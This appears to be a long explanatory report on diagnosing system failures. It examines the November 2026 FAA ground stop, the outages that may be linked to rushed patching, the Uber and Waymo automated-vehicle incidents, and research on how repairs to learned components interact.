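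The FAA directs high-altitude flights over the United States from 22 en route centres. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, 17 of them became unstable. Controllers reported that radar and radio signals were cutting in and out, at times on both the primary and the backup lines. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a nationwide ground stop, which kept aircraft from taking off. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. The stop was the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but did not attribute all of them directly to the stop (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

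The source of the trouble was far from most of those centres. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, had been installing a new router (a device that forwards data between networks) at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA found that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or only 200 to 250 a second, had destabilised its older equipment. The agency's early findings pointed to El Dorado and to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where technicians had installed another new router a few weeks earlier.

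The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites. This was in effect a counterfactual test on the running system, and it showed that the flood depended on at least one of them. Because both were blocked, the test could not show which one mattered. It also could not show why either router had malfunctioned.

The failure took much longer to explain. On 14 November, Duffy said that either an error by the contractor or faulty equipment had caused it. The FAA said on 15 November that the root cause was still under investigation. A day later, Focal News' *FAA, L3Harris Test Two Routers from Texas and Arkansas* (2026) reported that engineers from the FAA and the router manufacturers Juniper and Cisco were examining the two routers in Florida. L3Harris published its explanation on 30 November, 17 days after the failure, and FAA head Bryan Bedford gave his to Congress the next day.

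L3Harris attributed the failure to an incompatibility between two types of router. It said a recent move of one telecommunications circuit from copper wire to optical fibre had made the incompatibility worse, causing a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network. The company did not mention El Dorado or Amarillo, or explain why the flood reached centres across the country.

Bedford's account centred on the installation of the El Dorado router. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), he testified that technicians had tried and failed to install it on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, they still could not configure it properly because the fibre line had a flaw. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", setting off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooding the network with signals.

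Others had offered their own explanations, and each pointed to a different remedy:

| Who | What they blamed | Remedy it points to |
|---|---|---|
| L3Harris | Two incompatible types of router, made worse by the move to fibre | New software from the router's maker |
| Bedford | A forced installation on a flawed fibre line | Repair the line, and halt an installation that won't configure |
| The router's maker | Nothing in the device, which worked as the installer had configured it | Different settings |
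| President Trump | An "ancient" air traffic control system | Replacement of the system |

Most of these explanations can be true together. The flawed line may have kept the router from configuring, the forced installation may have put it into an abnormal state, the incompatibility may have turned that state into a flood, and the old equipment may have been unable to handle it. If so, correcting any one of these faults would have prevented the ground stop or made it smaller. In that case, each party chose one or two of the causes, and L3Harris and the maker each chose causes that someone else was responsible for fixing. Duffy had a reason to emphasise the system's age, since he nearly doubled his request for the FAA's overhaul to $50 billion after the failure.

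L3Harris blamed the change from copper to fibre, while Bedford blamed a defect in one fibre line. L3Harris has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic, so the change alone is not enough to cause an outage. Engineers could test the two accounts by forcing the same installation in a laboratory over a sound fibre line. If the flood still appeared, the defect was not necessary to cause it.

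The Amarillo router is the best available evidence on this point. It also misbehaved, although neither L3Harris nor Bedford is reported to have said that anyone forced its installation or that its line was flawed. This suggests a cause that the two routers shared, such as their software or settings. But the Amarillo router may only have reacted to the flood from El Dorado. A record of the first messages from each site should show whether it did. Without waiting for an answer, the FAA switched off the function involved on more than 60 other Juniper routers and stopped installing new ones.

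Officials also addressed who was responsible for the failure. Chappell (2026), in *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, reports that Bedford said the contractor had inadvertently triggered the stop while trying to solve a network problem. Bedford had also taken full responsibility as head of the agency. Duffy criticised L3Harris for taking too long to locate and contain the problem. That criticism concerns how long the failure lasted, so it would stand whichever account of its origin is right.

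### Several outages in one week

By the time the FAA's network recovered, people were already looking for a connection with the Microsoft outage. More failures followed on Monday 16 November, when JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble using their accounts and United Airlines delayed departures after losing several applications its pilots use. Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages the same week. News came on Tuesday that NSANet, the network on which NSA staff exchange classified information, had gone down. Apple's App Store and Apple Pay also failed that month.

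Many people online suspected an attack, possibly by AI agents, but officials rejected this. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the government saw no signs of a coordinated cyberattack, and Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, said he was 98 percent certain there hadn't been one. Microsoft and the FAA also reported no evidence of one. Their two outages have a detailed alternative explanation, so the case against an attack there doesn't depend on anyone's assurance. For the NSA and the banks, outsiders mostly have to rely on what officials said.

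A second explanation was that rushed patches (updates that fix software vulnerabilities) had caused the outages. AI models had found thousands of vulnerabilities in the preceding months, and organisations were hurrying to fix them before attackers could use them. *Inside the secret briefings* (Ibbetson, 2026) summarises a Washington Sun report that bank executives and NSA officials had privately told lawmakers that this rush caused the outages. The Sun cited three people familiar with the conversations. One congressional official said that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems were designed for.

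*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) both repeat the Washington Sun's story, so the three articles amount to one piece of evidence. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) adds a statement to Fortune in which a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the NSA outage and the "banking outages". Warner is the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so his office may have drawn on the same briefings.

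There is better evidence of pressure to patch. Forlini reports that Bank of America disclosed in October that it had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that staff cannot always test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit known vulnerabilities. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed "some" of the outages to a deluge of patches. None of this evidence links a particular bank's outage to a specific patch.

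The third explanation was coincidence. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was no reason to believe the incidents were linked. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier said that people see patterns whether or not they exist. Liz Fong-Jones, of the software company Honeycomb, said that the incidents had very little in common and that cascading failures are a decades-old problem.

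Walker's figures come from Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about online services. It received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. However, there had been only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five. The number of reports depends heavily on how many people an outage affects, and Deutscher puts the number of users without email at 450 million. The number of outages is more relevant to whether they had become more frequent, and it suggests they had not.

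A short calculation shows how surprising the clustering was. If major outages occur independently at a rate of five every 30 days, the average week has 5 × 7/30, or about 1.17. The Poisson formula, which applies to independent events, gives the probability of three or more in a given week as

1 − e^(−1.17) × (1 + 1.17 + 1.17²/2) ≈ 0.11

So about six weeks a year would have at least three major outages by chance. A common cause is therefore mostly unnecessary to explain the timing, but two outages could still share a cause without being unusually close together.

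The explanations have to be judged for each outage separately:

| Outage | Cause given publicly | Evidence of a patch for an AI-found flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | Windows defect from July, reduced capacity, Teams traffic, peak load | None. The July change was a fix, but Microsoft released it over several weeks |
| FAA, 13 November | Router installation, incompatibility, flawed fibre line | None. The work was an equipment upgrade |
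| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Internal software bug that delayed transactions with other banks | Warner's office and the Washington Sun's sources |
| Bank of America and Wells Fargo, same week | No detailed public account | Warner's office and the Washington Sun's sources, for banks in general |
| United Airlines, 16 November | Unspecified technology problem | None |
| NSANet, reported 17 November | Unspecified technical problem | Warner's office and the Washington Sun's sources |
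| Apple, November | Unspecified technical issue | None |

Rushed patching is therefore a plausible explanation for the bank and NSA outages, but a poor one for the two largest outages. Deutscher reports Clayton as saying that authorities believed the week's outages in general happened because companies were patching on a much larger scale. That does not fit the published accounts of the Microsoft and FAA failures. Chase's public explanation is compatible with the patching theory, because a patch can introduce a bug, but it did not mention a patch.

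The organisations concerned could settle the matter from their own records. They would need to show that someone installed a particular patch shortly before the failure, that the patch closed a flaw an AI model had found, and that removing it restored the service. Requiring the patch to be recent may be too strict, since the faulty update in the Microsoft case was more than three months old.

### What role AI had

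Even if the patching explanation is right, no AI model failed. The models found real flaws, as intended, which left people with more patches to install than they could test. Some of those patches may have broken ordinary software. Investigators can diagnose such a failure with the usual methods because the broken part is not a learned component. AI would be a background condition that raised the number of patches and therefore the chance of a bad one.

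A background condition such as a wave of urgent patches still matters for diagnosis, because it can introduce faults into many organisations, or into many parts of one system, within the same few weeks. De Kleer and Williams calculated the probability of several faults on the assumption that parts fail independently. During such a wave that assumption may not hold, so combinations of faults that an engineer would normally dismiss as too improbable are worth checking.

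Two other possible roles for AI came up that week. Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing to the outages. Walker notes that AI could also contribute less directly, by helping engineers write more software than reviewers can keep up with. In either case the fault could be in code that a model wrote, but none of the public explanations for the week's outages identifies such code.

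A model and the person who approved a bad patch may also share responsibility for it. Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, told Fortune that whoever approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. Forlini points out that it is unclear what information the AI tools had given the people who approved the fixes. If a tool's output had overstated the danger of a flaw, that output would be one of the causes. An investigator could check this only if the organisation had kept the recommendation.

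Experts disagreed about how to respond. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, told Walker that organisations were removing cross-checks, tests and safeguards to go faster. Steinhauer accepted some disruption in order to close the holes, and compared it to shutting a cracked bridge for repairs before it collapses. He expected the number of patches to peak and then fall. Geller (2026), in *What the hell is going on?*, is less optimistic and expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems not designed for current threats.

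### Can language models find the cause?

AI may also help with diagnosis. A large cloud system produces more logs and measurements during an outage than engineers can read, and researchers have tested whether language models can find the cause in them. OpenRCA, an early benchmark that Xu and colleagues published in 2025, contains 335 failures from three business software systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of records. A model has to identify the component where the failure began, the time, the reason, or some combination of these. Claude 3.5 did best in the original paper, solving 11.34 percent of the cases with an agent program built for the task. That model is now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

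The Microsoft outage would also be awkward to score in the task's format. A model could reasonably name the July defect, the Teams switch or the missing capacity as the reason, and could date the start to July, to the first isolated server failures or to the alert at 16:20 UTC. The most useful answer for the engineers that night would have included a warning that a repaired server would fail again unless many others came back online with it.

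## Automated vehicles: perception, planning, braking and the human operator

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In this failure, unlike the Microsoft and air traffic outages, the software had to recognise objects and an operator had the job of watching over it.

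The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash largely from the car's records, which Uber provided.

### How the software lost track of the pedestrian

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software detected objects, labelled each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", predicted its path, and planned the car's movement accordingly.

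The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, and from a goal that came with its label. For example, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history. It then had only a single position, which does not show movement, so it briefly could not tell a person crossing the road from one standing still.

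| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects the woman, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the last two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
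| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path. Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends, a warning sounds, and the software plans a gentle slowdown |

At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had kept the same label long enough to have some history, but its prediction was still wrong because it assumed the wrong goal for her. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

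The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because Uber's design did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's goals. The software could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only if it kept the pedestrian label throughout.

The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The rule that discarded the history worked as Uber designed it. The labels were wrong, but the NTSB notes that developers expect errors in a system that relies on machine learning and is still under development. An investigator who checked each part against its specification would have found little wrong, much as in Kuhn and de Kleer's circuit, where every gate works correctly.

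### One second without braking

Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g (71 percent of the acceleration due to gravity), or a more abrupt change in braking than the design allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software didn't alert the operator that it was suppressing braking. If it could still avoid a collision afterwards, it braked as hard as its limits permitted. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

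It is not clear that this lost second caused the death. When the suppression began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 73 feet, or 1.2 seconds, from the point of impact. The software allowed braking to increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the maximum of 7 from zero took 1.4 seconds. Based on the recorded speeds, immediate braking within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 30 to 35.

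The car could brake harder than the software allowed. Police tests at the site measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g. At that rate, a car travelling at 43 mph needs about 68 feet to stop (v²/2a), slightly less than the distance available. But brakes take a fraction of a second to reach full force, so even braking this hard would probably have led to a slower collision or a very near miss.

### The operator and the factory brakes

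The operator was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Uber let the software suppress braking because it expected an attentive operator to handle emergencies. But people supervising a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, an effect known as automation complacency. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing a system's failures when those failures are rarer. Improving the software can therefore make the operator less likely to catch the failures that remain.

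Suppose the software misses a serious hazard once in 10,000 miles and an attentive operator overlooks one such hazard in 100. Both then miss the same hazard once in a million miles. If the operator is looking away 34 percent of the time, this happens about once in 29,000 miles. Multiplying the first two figures would greatly underestimate the risk, because the operator's attention depends on how well the software drives.

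A good operator can also mask faults in the software. Operators told investigators that they regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. When an operator brakes for such a person, the software's weakness does no harm. Uber's record therefore gave little warning of this failure. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and in 33 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit the test car.

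Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, a driver and a passenger who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. It had also installed cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the video. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

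The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority.

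### Testing each correction

The counterfactual test gives these results:

| Element corrected | Would it have prevented the death? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian does not cross in front of the car | Almost certainly | No collision course |
| Operator watches the road | Probably | Clear view of the pedestrian and 2 to 4 seconds to respond |
| Volvo's emergency braking stays on | Probably | Volvo's simulation avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations |
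| All of Uber's later software changes | Probably | Uber's simulation began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact |
| Software keeps the tracking history, with no other change | Uncertain | Uber simulated this only together with other changes |
| No suppression, same braking limits | Uncertain | Impact at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 |
| Warning sounds a second earlier | Uncertain, probably not | Operator looked up at about that time anyway |
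| Second operator in the car | Uncertain | Might have seen the pedestrian or discouraged phone use, but had other tasks |

The result for an attentive operator is the best supported because it rests on braking tests and on checks of what a driver could see at the site. The car left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from where it hit the woman. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. This figure is cautious because it subtracts the stopping time from the time to impact, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. At 0.92 g the car needed only about 70 feet to stop, so the driver had closer to 2.7 seconds to start braking fully.

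Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. In the three variations that still ended in a collision, the impact speed was below 10 mph. The system's pedestrian function was specified for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began. The British organisation Thatcham Research supplied better evidence by driving a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, at the speed of the original crash. The car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

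Uber's simulation used software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer suppressed emergency braking. The simulated car classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact. This shows that the later software would probably have saved her, but not which change was necessary. Keeping the history might have helped little if the software still predicted that she would travel along the lane. Likewise, repairing one of the two faults in the five-part circuit left the output wrong.

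Several corrections pass, and they belong to different parts of the system, so here too the test does not pick out one cause.

### What the Board named as the cause

The Board had to write a single statement of probable cause, which was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It attributed three contributing factors to Uber's poor safety culture: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. The other contributing factors were the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that state bodies had collected no safety information from the companies testing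 in Arizona.

One objection to this wording is that naming the operator first understates the design's role. The statement omits the discarded tracking history, the suppressed braking and the disabled Volvo system, although the Board criticised all three in its findings. The Board also called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. If most people would eventually stop watching, replacing this operator with another would not remove the danger.

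There is also a good case for the Board's wording. Everyone involved expected experimental software to make mistakes, and the operator was there to catch them. She had enough time to do so and was breaking a rule she knew. Naming a classification error as the cause would therefore explain little. In a concurring statement, Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that humans could have prevented the crash but did not. However, he also applied the phrase "automation complacency" to Uber's decision to remove the second person.

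The wording had little effect on the Board's six recommendations, which were addressed to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and an association of state vehicle authorities. It also did not keep readers from holding Uber responsible. *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* (2019), an article in the workplace safety trade magazine ISHN, says that the Board's report assigned most of the blame to Uber.

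The statement is accurate about the last missed chance to prevent the death, but it is a poor summary for engineers who want to prevent the next one. They need the findings about the design, which explain why so much depended on one person's attention.

### Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut

People are still part of the system when a car has no driver. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has remote staff who answer queries from its cars. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused the cars to send more queries than the staff could promptly answer.

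Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Traffic signals had gone dark at major intersections.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Because so many signals were out at once, requests spiked and a backlog formed. Some cars waited for an answer, adding to the congestion on already overloaded streets.

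A moderate overload can stop cars for a long time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the staff can answer 30 requests a minute and usually receive 10. If a power cut raises requests to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a car that sends a new one must wait 10 minutes, even though the staff are working at full speed and each car is following a reasonable rule.

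Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale, and says they worked well during smaller outages. They were a latent fault that became harmful when a larger power cut affected a larger fleet. A team with enough staff to handle requests that arrive at different times may be overwhelmed when one event triggers many at once.

Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, observed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the gridlock could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as independent. Diagnosis is also harder, because any single car's record would show only a sensible request and a late answer. An investigator would need the whole fleet's requests in order of arrival to see the backlog.

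Waymo attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. That is plausible, but it gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times, so outsiders cannot tell how much its cars contributed. The company eventually paused its service in the area and told cars to pull over. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the backlog in a similar outage, but the cars will also make more decisions without human help.

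### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

Remote staff can also give a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was facing the other way on an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. State law required traffic in both directions to wait.

According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

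Two days after the NTSB published these preliminary facts, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The headline overstated the findings, because the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause. The agent's answer does pass the counterfactual test, since the car would presumably have remained stopped if the agent had answered "Yes". But the car would also have remained stopped if Waymo had designed it to wait whenever it detected the signals, whatever the agent replied. Whether the answer or the design looks like the cause depends on whether the agent was supposed to advise the software or overrule it.

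Other incidents suggest that the agent's mistake is at most part of the explanation. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo acknowledged that its cars had sometimes stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus was still signalling. The company had updated the software to correct this. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), Waymo said the update was complete on 17 November 2025, almost two months before the Austin car drove on.

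Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after the update. The agency opened a new investigation on 6 November 2026 to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, while Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but indirect evidence, because a car can pass a school bus without getting a citation.

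Failures may continue after a repair because the update did not fix the original fault, or because it fixed that fault and left another, such as unreliable answers from remote staff. Waymo's records should show which happened. If the cars requested help before most of the later violations and received wrong answers, the remote assistance procedure needs attention. If they usually set off without requesting help, the fault is in the software, and training the remote staff better would not correct it.

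## An image-captioning system whose parts were repaired one at a time

As with Waymo's school bus update, a sensible repair can leave a failure in place, so engineers would like to know which repair will help before they spend months building it. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) describes a counterfactual test for this in a system of learned components. The researchers paid people to do one component's job correctly, fed the result back into the system, and checked whether the final output improved.

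### How people stood in for a repaired component

The system wrote captions for photographs, for uses such as describing images to people who cannot see them. Each image passed through three learned components:

| Component | What it did | What workers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Visual detector | Listed objects and activities in the image, with a score for each word | Removed wrong words and added missing ones |
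| Language model | Wrote the 500 most likely captions from those words, without access to the image | Removed captions that made no sense or were not fluent |
| Reranker | Compared the captions with the image and picked the best match | Picked the best of the top ten captions |

(This language model was a small statistical model of word sequences, much simpler than the programs that now go by the name.)

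The researchers drew 1,000 images at random from a public collection and recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Several workers made each correction. The majority's version replaced the component's output, and the rest of the system ran as usual. In one case, workers replaced "kite" with "umbrella" in the detector's list, the language model wrote captions from the new list, and the final caption became satisfactory.

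To repair the language model, the researchers deleted the captions that workers had rejected and then ran the reranker. Nobody could check 500 captions for every image, so workers saw only the reranker's top ten. To repair the reranker, the researchers used the workers' favourite caption as the final output. When they combined repairs, they applied them in order, so workers chose among captions that already reflected the corrected word list.

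Workers also rated the final captions from 1 to 5 for accuracy, detail, language and overall quality, and judged whether they made sense. The researchers left "overall quality" undefined so that workers would decide what mattered most. A caption counted as satisfactory if a majority rated it 4 or 5 overall. The corrections and ratings cost at most $1,850 in total.

### What each repair gained

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
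|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. Correcting the reranker has the advantage of directly changing the final caption, because the reranker runs last. But it can only choose among the captions it receives. For 19.2 percent of the images, most workers found no good caption in the top ten, so repairing the reranker alone could not have satisfied most workers on more than about 81 percent of images. The combined repair exceeded that limit because the earlier corrections gave the reranker better captions to choose from.

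Correcting only the objects (nouns) in the detector's output raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1 percent, while correcting only the activities (verbs) lowered it slightly, to 57.1 percent. Nushi and colleagues attribute the drop to the language model, which often could not build a sensible sentence around the right verb and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

That drop of 0.7 points could be chance, since a share near 58 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points with 1,000 images. The same caution applies to the combined repair, which gained only 1.6 points more than the 27.5-point sum of the three separate gains. The evidence that components interfere with each other therefore comes mostly from individual images rather than from these totals.

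The gains also don't reliably indicate how much effort each repair would take. Workers simulated components that perform about as well as a person, which for the reranker essentially meant letting people choose the caption. An engineer's improved component would usually perform worse than that.

### Two obstacles to assigning blame

One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57, the language model had built an odd sentence around it, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. A better result at any of the three stages might have kept the blender out. Nushi and colleagues call this entanglement, meaning that how good a component appears depends on the errors that reach it, so its output alone doesn't show how much of a failure it caused.

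The other obstacle is non-monotonic error, which means that improving one part can make the whole worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed "computer", which happened to lead to a less mistaken caption. When workers corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead.

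Training can produce the same effect without any luck. Suppose a sensor reads 3 units too high, and engineers train a second component to predict the true value from its readings. The second component learns to subtract 3. If the true value is 10, the possible repairs give these results:

| Sensor | Second component | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 13 | Subtracts 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Repaired, reads 10 | Subtracts 3 | 7 | 3 |
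| Reads 13 | Subtracts nothing | 13 | 3 |
| Repaired, reads 10 | Subtracts nothing | 10 | 0 |

Repairing the sensor alone makes a correct output wrong by 3. An engineer who saw this would naturally blame the repair and undo it. The second component may not even be faulty, because subtracting 3 is wrong only after the sensor is repaired.

Training causes the errors to cancel here, whereas in the circuit of multipliers and adders two errors cancelled by chance. A component that receives another's output scores better if it compensates for the other's consistent errors, so engineers should expect compensating errors wherever they train one component on the output of another.

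### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

Engineers had met this problem in commercial systems before the captioning experiment. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues summarized their experience at Google in the rule "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how much weight to give each input, and the best weight for one depends on the others, so changing one input may change the best weights for all the rest. Sculley and colleagues extended the rule to training settings and the choice of data.

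One example from Sculley and colleagues is the sensor problem in an office setting. A model has adapted to a badly calibrated input signal, and the team that owns the signal corrects it without telling anyone. The model's predictions suddenly go wrong. Sometimes the signal's owners do not know who uses it, so nobody may connect the two events. Sculley and colleagues also describe engineers who add a small model to correct the output of an existing one, then another to correct that. This can lead to what they call an improvement deadlock, where making any single component more accurate harms the system.

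Components can be entangled even when neither uses the other's output. Suppose three classifiers vote on a yes-or-no question. A and C are right 80 percent of the time and B 85 percent, and their errors are independent, so the majority is right about 91 percent of the time. An engineer then improves A to 85 percent, but the new version makes the same mistakes as B. A and B now always agree, so C's vote never changes the result, and the system is right only 85 percent of the time.

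Retraining everything downstream after each repair works in the sensor example, because the second component would learn to subtract nothing. But Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining can also fail. They studied software that detects cars and pedestrians using two side-by-side cameras. An object appears in a slightly different place in each camera's image, and its distance equals a constant divided by this shift, called disparity. One model estimated disparity, and separate detectors used the resulting three-dimensional map to find cars and pedestrians.

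Wu and colleagues replaced the disparity model with a more accurate one, which lowered the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and retrained the detectors on the new model's output. Car detection still fell from 39.9 to 38.8 on a standard score out of 100. One pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6, while another's stayed at about 43.

The formula for distance explains the car result. A given error in disparity causes a distance error that grows with the square of the distance, so it is about four times as large at 40 metres as at 20. The old model had learned to minimise errors in distance, which made it more accurate for faraway objects. The new one had learned to minimise errors in disparity, which made it more accurate close up but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were. Its disparity errors were smaller overall, but the car detector needed accurate distances for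 faraway objects.

The pedestrian result needed another explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the map had become more accurate. Wu and colleagues suspected that the cause was the distant pedestrians in the training data, whose shapes were now noisier. They retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only, and the new disparity model then helped, raising the first detector's score from 30.5 to 34.2. This is good evidence for their explanation because the experiment changed only the suspected cause.

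Similar trouble occurs with large language models. In *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025), researchers used the model that had scored best on each stage of a chip-design workflow to run that stage. This did not raise the end-to-end success rate, and one stage did worse than in any workflow that used a single model throughout. The researchers suggest that one model's output may be poorly structured for the next model to use.

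Taken literally, the 2015 rule is too strong. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language model, including tools, memory and a planning step. For a small model on a question-answering test, a formula that gave each addition one fixed value explained 92 percent of the variation in scores. Adding terms for pairs of additions made the formula's predictions for left-out combinations worse. Additions could lower the score, which was 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five, but their effects were mostly independent of each other. This agrees with the captioning totals. Testing one component at a time may be a reasonable way to set priorities for a whole system, even though it can mislead about a particular failure.

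### Relations in place of missing specifications

Nushi and colleagues' method needs people who can recognise a correct intermediate output, and every correction costs money. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) propose an automatic alternative in *SETA*. Their software alters an input in a way that should make little difference and checks whether each component's output stays consistent. For example, adding fog to a photograph should not change the speed limit that a component reads from a sign. Such a rule, called a metamorphic relation, partly replaces the exact specification that model-based diagnosis requires, and nobody has to know the correct answer.

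SETA runs the system on many pairs of original and altered inputs. It counts a pair as a system failure if any component breaks one of its relations. The failure contribution of component i is then

FCᵢ = (failures in which component i broke a relation) / (all failures)

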